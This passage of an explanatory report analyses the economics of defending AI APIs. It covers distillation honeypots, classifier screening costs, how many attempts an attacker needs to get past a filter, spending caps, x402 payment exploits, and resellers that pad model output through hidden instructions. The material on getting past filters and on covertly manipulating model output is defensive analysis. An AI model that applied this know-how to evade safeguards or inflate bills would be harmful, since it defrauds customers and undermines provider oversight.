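3. If the program asks about that topic, the answer mentions further useless topics, and the program keeps spending queries on them.

Dai and Dong tested the honeypot on copies of GPT-4.1's medical, financial and legal knowledge. The copier had 100 to 2,000 queries to train a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The honeypot reduced how often the copy gave the same answers as the original by 6.2% on average, without making answers to honest users less accurate. If a copy would otherwise have matched the original on 70% of the test questions, it would match on roughly 65%.

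That effect is modest even against the kind of copier the honeypot was designed for, and Dai and Dong expect it to be weaker against copiers that choose their questions differently. The size of the experiment is a bigger limitation. At 2.8 cents each, its 2,000 queries cost $56. MiniMax's alleged campaign was 6,500 times as large, so a program on that scale that asked once about each of the 1,500 topics would waste about one query in 9,000. A provider would need a far larger honeypot to waste a noticeable share.

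Even a honeypot that wasted half of all queries would only double the copier's bill. The higher estimate for the three Chinese companies would rise from $4 million to $8 million, still a small part of what a leading model costs to develop. The honeypot also wastes questions about facts, whereas Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax wanted skills such as programming and tool use. Anthropic is developing safeguards meant to make Claude's answers less useful for copying without making them worse for customers, but it has given no measure of their effect.

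### What screening costs

If neither the price nor a honeypot stops these attackers, the provider has to recognize them and refuse to serve them. It can't know in advance which queries are attacks, so it pays to screen all of them. Suppose screening costs $0.0001 per query, a hundredth of a cent, and one query in 100,000 is an attack. The provider then spends $10 on screening for each attack that passes through the filter. If the filter catches four attacks in five, each attack it stops costs $12.50. In general,

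cost per attack stopped = screening cost per query / (share of attacks × share caught)

Rarer attacks cost more to find. At one attack in 10 million queries, the same filter would cost $1,250 for each attack it stopped.

Anthropic has published figures for two versions of such a filter, developed mainly to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check questions and answers against a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. These models increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary queries. The successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds about 1% to the computing and wrongly refuses about 0.05% of queries.

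Most of the saving comes from screening in two stages. A very cheap check screens every exchange, using calculations the model has already made while answering, and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. If the cheap check added 0.1% to the cost of a query, and 5% of queries went on to a check that added 20%, the average added cost would be 1.1%.

The next table applies both versions to 100,000 typical queries to Fable, one of them an attack. It assumes that computing costs follow Fable's prices and that a wrong refusal wastes a minute of the user's time, worth 25 cents at $15 an hour.

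| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $664 | $28 |
| Honest queries refused | 380 | 50 |
| Cost to those users | $95 | $12.50 |
| Total for each attack screened | $759 | $40.50 |

By this calculation, the newer version is about 19 times cheaper. Both versions would be worth using against an attack that costs its victim $100,000, but not against a fraud that costs $20. Wrong refusals now make up nearly a third of the total cost, up from an eighth, so making fewer mistakes would help more than saving more on computing.

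Refusals also fall unevenly across users, which an average of a minute per refusal doesn't show. Someone who asks for a recipe will almost never trigger a filter for biological weapons, but a virologist might trigger it several times a day and eventually move to another provider. A filter against hacking would create the same problem for people who test their own company's security. One response is OpenAI's program for verified security specialists, who get fewer refusals after an identity check.

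A filter that judges each exchange separately will miss most copying. Anthropic's example is a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might send. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Finding that pattern requires software that compares accounts. Anthropic says it has built such software and shares its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers.

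### How many attempts a success takes

Screening can make attacking unprofitable without catching every attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs an average of N = 1/p attempts to succeed. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves them where they started, with another N to go on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. A filter that lets one attempt in 50 succeed forces the attacker to make 50 attempts on average, while honest customers still pay the ordinary price for each query.

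The attack condition is then V > (c + F/m)/p. Halving p doubles the attacker's cost per success, as would doubling both the token price and the account price.

A blocked attempt often costs the attacker less than a successful one. If the filter stops a $168 network attack after a tenth of the work, the attacker pays about $17 for the failure. Quick detection protects the victim but saves the attacker money on tokens, so the provider also needs to close the account. The table shows the average cost of one success under these assumptions. In the last two columns, the attacker loses an account with every blocked attempt.

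| Attempts that succeed | $20 account survives failures | $20 account closed after each failure | $100 account closed after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $188 | $188 | $268 |
| 1 in 10 | $339 | $519 | $1,319 |
| 1 in 50 | $1,011 | $1,991 | $5,991 |

If a success is worth $5,000 to the attacker, only the combination of a strict filter, quick closure and expensive accounts makes the attack unprofitable. Against any one of these measures alone, the attacker still makes a comfortable profit. If a success is worth $100,000, the combination isn't enough, and the filter would have to let through fewer than about one attempt in 850 to make the attack unprofitable.

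The calculation depends on p, which is hard to measure from a few trials. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's earlier network, which suggests 3.3 attempts per success, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures will need fewer than 1/p attempts, and one who finds a request that works may be able to reuse it until the provider fixes the weakness. If the fix takes three months, the attacker can spread the cost of one search over many victims, whereas a provider that fixes weaknesses within a day forces the attacker to keep paying for new searches.

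None of this applies to attackers who run a model on their own or rented machines. Carlini and colleagues made the same point about monitoring, and advised people who run computer systems to prepare defenses that don't depend on it. Some of those defenses are cheap. The search of 200 browser extensions cost $1.35 per extension, which the store that distributes them could easily afford. Getting the flaws fixed was harder, because only one of the developers the researchers warned replied.

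How long screening can hold back a new ability therefore depends on how soon a freely available model gains it. In its 2025 internal evaluations, AISI found that freely available models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, and it has since measured smaller gaps. AISI cautioned that these results don't predict whether freely available models will match more recent advances, such as those of Claude Mythos Preview.

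## Spending limits, billing and who bears the loss

No filter stops every abusive query, so whoever pays the bill also has to limit spending on the queries that get through. In some of the thefts that Google's threat researchers described, charges rose by more than $100,000 in a day, or more than $4,100 an hour. Depending on the controls on the account, a theft at that rate could cost the victim $5,000 or several hundred thousand dollars.

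### What each control would save

The simplest control is a maximum number of output tokens per request. The shop in the earlier examples can set it to 500, and visitors to its chatbot can't change it because the shop's server writes the requests. But a thief with the shop's API key writes their own requests and can choose their own maximum.

Rate limits apply to a thief too, but large customers need high limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Fable 5.2 on the lowest standard tier, or $8 a minute and about $11,500 a day. The highest standard tier allows about $92,000 a day. A thief can spend more than that, because text the model reads from the cache doesn't count toward the limits and most other models have separate limits. Anthropic also restricts how far an account's use of a model can jump above its recent peak. This blocks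 a sudden burst, but the limit rises with each minute of successful use, so a thief can gradually reach the full rate.

Prepaid credit limits the loss to the balance. Most organizations pay this way at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, and it is the default for new users of the Gemini API, according to Google's *Billing*. Someone with $5,000 of credit, the most Google accepts in advance, would lose it in 72 minutes. But both companies offer automatic reloading, which buys more credit when the balance runs low. With Google's example settings, which add $100 whenever the balance falls below $30, the account would reload about a thousand times a day. Google lets customers set a monthly limit on these reloads.

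An alert's value depends on how old the billing data is and how soon somebody acts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates the billing data for its budget alerts up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. In that time the bill can grow by $33,000 to $50,000. In August, AWS (2026) extended its automatic detection of unusual spending to Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock, its service for renting models.

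The assumed theft in the table costs $100,000 a day and, without controls, would run for three days and cost $300,000. Each row applies only one control.

| Control | Assumption | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum output per request | The thief sets it | $300,000 | None |
| Rate limit | Anthropic's highest standard tier, Fable only, nothing cached | $276,000 | $24,000 |
| Prepaid credit, automatic reload | No monthly limit on reloads | $300,000 | None |
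| Prepaid credit, no reload | $5,000 balance | $5,000 | $295,000 |
| Slow alert | Data 12 hours old, 8 more hours until someone acts | $83,000 | $217,000 |
| Fast alert | Data 10 minutes old, someone acts within an hour | $4,900 | $295,100 |
| Hard spending cap | $5,000 limit, 10-minute delay | $5,700 | $294,300 |

A fast alert saves as much as the cap, provided that somebody is awake to disable the key.

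### Which caps are on by default

The main model providers all set some monthly limit on ordinary accounts, and all let customers set a lower one.

| Service | Automatic monthly limit | Limit the customer can set | Delay before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | $500, $1,000 or $200,000, by tier | Organization or workspace | No published figure |
| OpenAI's API | Varies by tier | Organization or project | Short, no published figure |
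| Google's Gemini API | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 and up, by tier | Project | About 10 minutes |

The automatic limits protect new customers best. Google moves an account to its highest tier, where the cap starts at $20,000, once the account has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since its first payment. Google's automatic caps began in April 2026, two months after the Reddit user's $82,314 bill. That user normally spent $180 a month, enough to qualify an account for the highest tier within six months. A thief's charges can also help an account qualify, since the tier depends on what the account has paid.

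OpenAI has introduced, removed and restored hard spending limits. When it introduced monthly caps for individual projects, Willison (2024) wrote that it was finally safe to publish an odd demonstration without risking "accidental bankruptcy". Later, customers complained in the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that OpenAI had turned the cap on a whole organization into an alert without notice. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the same change for projects. Hard limits are now available again, as OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains, but usage can continue past the chosen amount unless the customer turns on enforcement.

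A monthly cap also has to leave room for a full month of legitimate use. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month and sets a cap of $60,000. A thief who gains access on the first of the month could spend nearly all of the $60,000 in 14 hours. A daily cap of $3,000 would stop the thief in about 43 minutes, but OpenAI supports only monthly hard limits. Companies whose programmers reach Claude through Anthropic's gateway software can set a daily cap for each programmer, which the gateway checks at every request (Anthropic, *Claude apps gateway spend limits*).

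Customers who rent models through a general cloud account often have to arrange their own protection against high bills. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes an optional cap on one service in one project. The cap uses quick cost estimates because final figures can take more than 24 hours to appear. AWS is introducing a spending limit for whole projects, but so far only some customers have it. For Bedrock, AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that alerts don't stop spending and that a hard limit needs extra automation.

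AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two ways to automate such limits. One uses billing data, with a delay of around an hour, and costs about $3.50 a month to run. The other uses request logs, works almost immediately and costs about $15.50 a month. In the $100,000-a-day theft, acting an hour sooner would save about $4,000 for an extra $12 a month.

### When the attacker wants to reach the cap

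A spending cap limits the bill by stopping the service, and some attackers want the service stopped. Suppose the shop puts a $500 monthly cap on its chatbot, which runs on Fable at 2.8 cents a query. A dismissed employee needs about 17,900 queries to reach the cap. If accounts cost $1 each and last for 500 queries, the attack takes 36 accounts and costs $36. Without the cap, the same attack would cost the shop $500 and the chatbot would keep working. With the cap, the chatbot stops until the next month or until somebody raises the limit. If it brings in $200 of profit a day and nobody acts for 20 days, the shop loses $4,000 on top of the $500.

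Raising the limit helps only once the shop has blocked the attacker. If a Google Cloud customer lifts a cap by hand, it doesn't act again that month unless the customer also sets a higher amount. Service can take up to an hour to return to normal. The new AWS limit is harsher because it stops everything in the project, including any website or database. If the customer takes no action for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS intends the limit mainly for experiments and learning, and recommends it for live services only where a brief interruption is acceptable.

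Caps can also stop service by mistake. In the forum post *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Google customer reported being locked out for about 15 hours, although the spending page showed only ¥9,089 of usage. Another customer, who signed as Donald, objected to Google's automatic caps altogether and asked why it couldn't just charge its customers.

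Splitting the account into projects with separate caps reduces the damage. If the public chatbot and the staff's tools are in different projects, the staff can still use theirs after an attacker exhausts the chatbot's cap. A per-visitor limit well below the cap forces the attacker to pay for many accounts. The shop can then set the cap at several times its normal bill and keep it for thefts or bugs that nothing else has caught.

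### Paying for each request with x402

The shop could avoid most of this risk by collecting the money before it does the work. Card fees make that impractical for a 3-cent answer, but software agents now make such small payments through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, counted about 130 million transactions by May 2026, though monthly volume had fallen since late 2025. The name comes from a code for "Payment Required" that the web's designers reserved and hardly anyone used. A purchase works like this:

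1. The agent asks a seller's server for something, such as a document or an AI model's answer.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A payment service, called a facilitator, checks the signature and the agent's balance.
5. The seller delivers, and the facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger.

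Checking a payment takes milliseconds but settling it takes longer, so many sellers deliver before they have the money. Ling and colleagues used this delay to get work without paying for it. In one test, they sent 20 copies of a paid request at once and repeated this 50 times. In 6% of the rounds, the seller delivered twice for one payment.

The gap matters more when the price depends on the length of an answer. The agent then authorizes a maximum, and the seller deducts the actual cost afterwards. Ling and colleagues authorized 1 cent and sent 50 requests at the same moment. Each request passed the balance check, because none of the others had settled yet. The seller produced 4.7 cents' worth of text and collected 0.1 cents. In another test, the agent disconnected after receiving 500 tokens, and the seller never collected anything. (Anthropic charges for a request that was on track to succeed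 even if the customer disconnects.)

At that model's prices, getting $100 worth of text for free would take more than 100,000 requests. Few sellers are exposed to this version so far. Ling and colleagues found 39 services, from eight merchants, that declared the pay-up-to-a-maximum scheme. They measured how many were vulnerable, not how many had lost money.

A seller can close most of the gap by withholding the answer until the payment settles. An attacker who wanted the text then gets nothing, but the seller has still paid for the computing, so this doesn't stop someone who wants to harm the seller. A stricter version moves the maximum charge into a temporary account before the work starts and refunds whatever isn't spent. For long answers, Ling and colleagues propose collecting payment every 1,000 tokens, so that an agent that disconnects leaves at most 0.1 cents unpaid.

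Ling and colleagues tested a combination of such defenses in 500 attack trials, and none of the attacks succeeded. The defenses added 28 milliseconds, or 2.8%, to a typical request. A mathematical model predicts that they reduce the attacker's leverage, roughly the damage done for each dollar spent, from 8.7 to 0.9. The merchant's cost of reasoning reportedly fell by 47%, from 0.87 to 0.46 cents a call, but this figure is less certain than the trial results because the paper lists it as a measurement in one place and calls it "calibrated" in another. The saving also comes from charging payers for some of the reasoning, which moves the cost to them. Ling and colleagues project monthly losses of $3,000 to $1.18 million, depending on the model, assuming 50 million transactions a month, 5% of them hostile.

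### Hidden reasoning and the price of an answer

A reasoning model can produce the same short answer after very different amounts of hidden reasoning, so a price based only on the visible answer can't match the seller's cost for every query. Suppose the answer "yes" costs the seller 1 cent after a little reasoning and $1 after a lot. If the seller charges 1 cent, an attacker who asks a question that needs a lot of reasoning makes the seller spend 100 times what the attacker pays. If the seller charges $1, an honest buyer with an easy question pays 100 times what the answer cost to produce.

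Ling and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. If P is the price, the honest buyer overpays by a factor of P/C_min and the attacker underpays by a factor of C_max/P. Multiplying the two gives

(P/C_min) × (C_max/P) = C_max/C_min

The price cancels out when the two factors are multiplied, so reducing one always increases the other. The best compromise makes both equal to the square root of C_max/C_min. In the example, this gives a price of 10 cents, which is ten times too high at the minimum cost and ten times too low at the maximum.

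Ling and colleagues estimate that attackers could raise the seller's cost by factors of 35 to 3,213 across ten models, but these are projections based partly on other people's research, so the range in practice is uncertain. Even modest increases can cause sellers to lose money. Among x402 services that charge a fixed price for variable work, the median price was 1 cent, while 2,000 hidden tokens on Fable cost 8 cents.

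A seller can escape the dilemma by charging for the hidden tokens, as OpenAI does. The buyer then has to trust the seller's count.

### When the seller runs the meter

A dishonest reseller that reported 3,000 hidden tokens instead of 2,000 would raise the customer's bill from 8 cents to 12, and the customer would see the same answer. Researchers have proposed ways to check such counts, but some need the provider's cooperation. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of commercial gateways that found bills that deviated by up to 62.8%.

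Chen and colleagues studied a form of overcharging in which the token count is accurate but the seller secretly makes the model write more, for example by adding an instruction to consider the question from several perspectives. They tested five methods on four open models. Every method made answers at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An AI judge rated most answers produced by the subtler methods as natural.

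A customer can't detect padding from length alone without knowing how long an honest answer would have been. Chen and colleagues noticed that a model already padding its answers has little room to pad them further. Their test sends 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. An honest service normally gives much longer answers to the second version. If several answers grow by 60% or less, or get shorter, the test flags the service. It wrongly flagged an honest service with no hidden instructions in about one trial in 5,000.

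Chen and colleagues applied the test to 15 third-party services that sold access to OpenAI's models, and it flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove manipulation. Six of them only just reached the threshold. The test flagged seven of the 11 services selling other models, but none of the four selling the older GPT-4o mini scored above zero, so differences between the models may explain some of the results.

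A dishonest seller who pads answers to bill for more tokens gains less than the customer's extra bill, because longer answers cost more to produce. A reseller that pays the provider for every token and adds a 10% markup earns less than a tenth of the extra charge. On a flat-price subscription, the seller instead saves money by making answers shorter. A spending cap limits how much padding can cost the customer but doesn't show that it is happening.

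### Who should pay for stolen use

The classic argument about liability for fraud comes from cash machines. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, compares how the United States and Britain handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks became careless and suffered a wave of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud. Banks ran the machines in both countries, but only the American banks lost money when the machines were insecure, so they had more reason to prevent fraud. This explanation is convincing, though the comparison isn't a controlled experiment because the two countries differ in many other ways.

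The economist Hal Varian argued in a 2000 newspaper column that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. For stolen model access, that depends on how the theft happened. A deployer that publishes its key in its code could have prevented the theft more easily than anyone else. In another case, website owners had safely published keys for years before those keys gained access to Gemini, and Google was better placed to prevent that. A visitor to the shop's chatbot can't prevent either problem.

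Once a theft is under way, the provider is better placed than the victim to stop it because it sees the requests first, but it may profit by doing nothing. Suppose computing costs the provider 40% of its list price. If the victim pays a fraudulent bill of $100,000, the provider makes $60,000 on the theft. If the provider has to cancel the bill, it loses $40,000, so it has a much stronger reason to watch for sudden jumps in an account's spending.

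Published terms mostly leave the loss with the customer. Anthropic doesn't refund purchased credit, and Google refunds it only when a customer switches to paying after use. As written, neither rule makes an exception for stolen keys. Google also charges customers for usage during the delay before a spending cap takes effect, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. At $100,000 a day, a ten-minute delay costs about $700. Only Google can shorten the delay, so by Varian's rule it should bear that part of the loss. AWS comes closer to this with its new limit, which it describes as the most a customer will pay for a project in a month.

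Providers sometimes forgive a bill and occasionally change their billing rules. In *How an Empty S3 Bucket Can Make Your AWS Bill Explode* (2024), the engineer Maciej Pocwierz described being charged more than $1,300 for an empty AWS storage bucket. A popular program's default settings contained the bucket's name, so strangers' computers had sent it nearly 100 million requests in a day. AWS rejected the requests but still charged him for them. He could have done little to prevent this except choose a less predictable name. AWS cancelled the bill as an exception, and within weeks it stopped charging customers for unauthorized requests of this kind.

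### Why full refunds would cause trouble

If providers refunded all charges from stolen keys, customers would have less reason to protect their keys. Suppose an hour's work worth $50 lowers a company's yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 0.5%, and an average theft costs $50,000. The work prevents an expected loss of $750 a year. With a full refund, the company would save nothing by doing it. If the company had to pay the first $5,000 of any theft, the work would save it an average of $75 a year, still more than the $50 it costs.

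Full refunds would also invite false claims. A customer could sell access to their own account and then report the key stolen, and the provider would find it hard to distinguish this from a real theft. Credit cards raise a similar problem, and American law limits the holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. A limit that low would give a company little reason to guard a key that can be used to run up $100,000 in charges in a day.

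Customers could be liable for losses up to their own spending cap, and providers for anything above it. Customers who wanted less risk could choose a lower cap and accept more interruptions, and providers would have a reason to enforce caps with less delay. Customers without a cap would need a default, and the automatic limits for new accounts already come close to one. An exception would be fair when the provider's own mistake made a theft possible.

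### Applications that use the customer's own key

An application that asks users for their own API key makes them responsible for paying and monitoring the bill. They can limit their losses by creating a separate project for each application, with its own key and a spending cap somewhat above normal use. Someone who usually spends $10 a month might set a cap of $20. If the application has a bug or leaks the key, the loss stays near $20 and the user's other applications keep working. Prepaid credit alone doesn't give the same protection at Google, where every key on the billing account stops working when the shared balance reaches zero.

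If 10,000 users each spend ten minutes a month checking their bills, that adds up to nearly 1,700 hours a month. The application's maker could add a running total and a default limit in much less time. Under Varian's rule, the maker should pay when a bug in the program runs up the bill, and the user should pay when they were careless with the key. But the provider sees only the user's key either way, so it bills the user, who would then have to recover the money from the maker if a bug was at fault.
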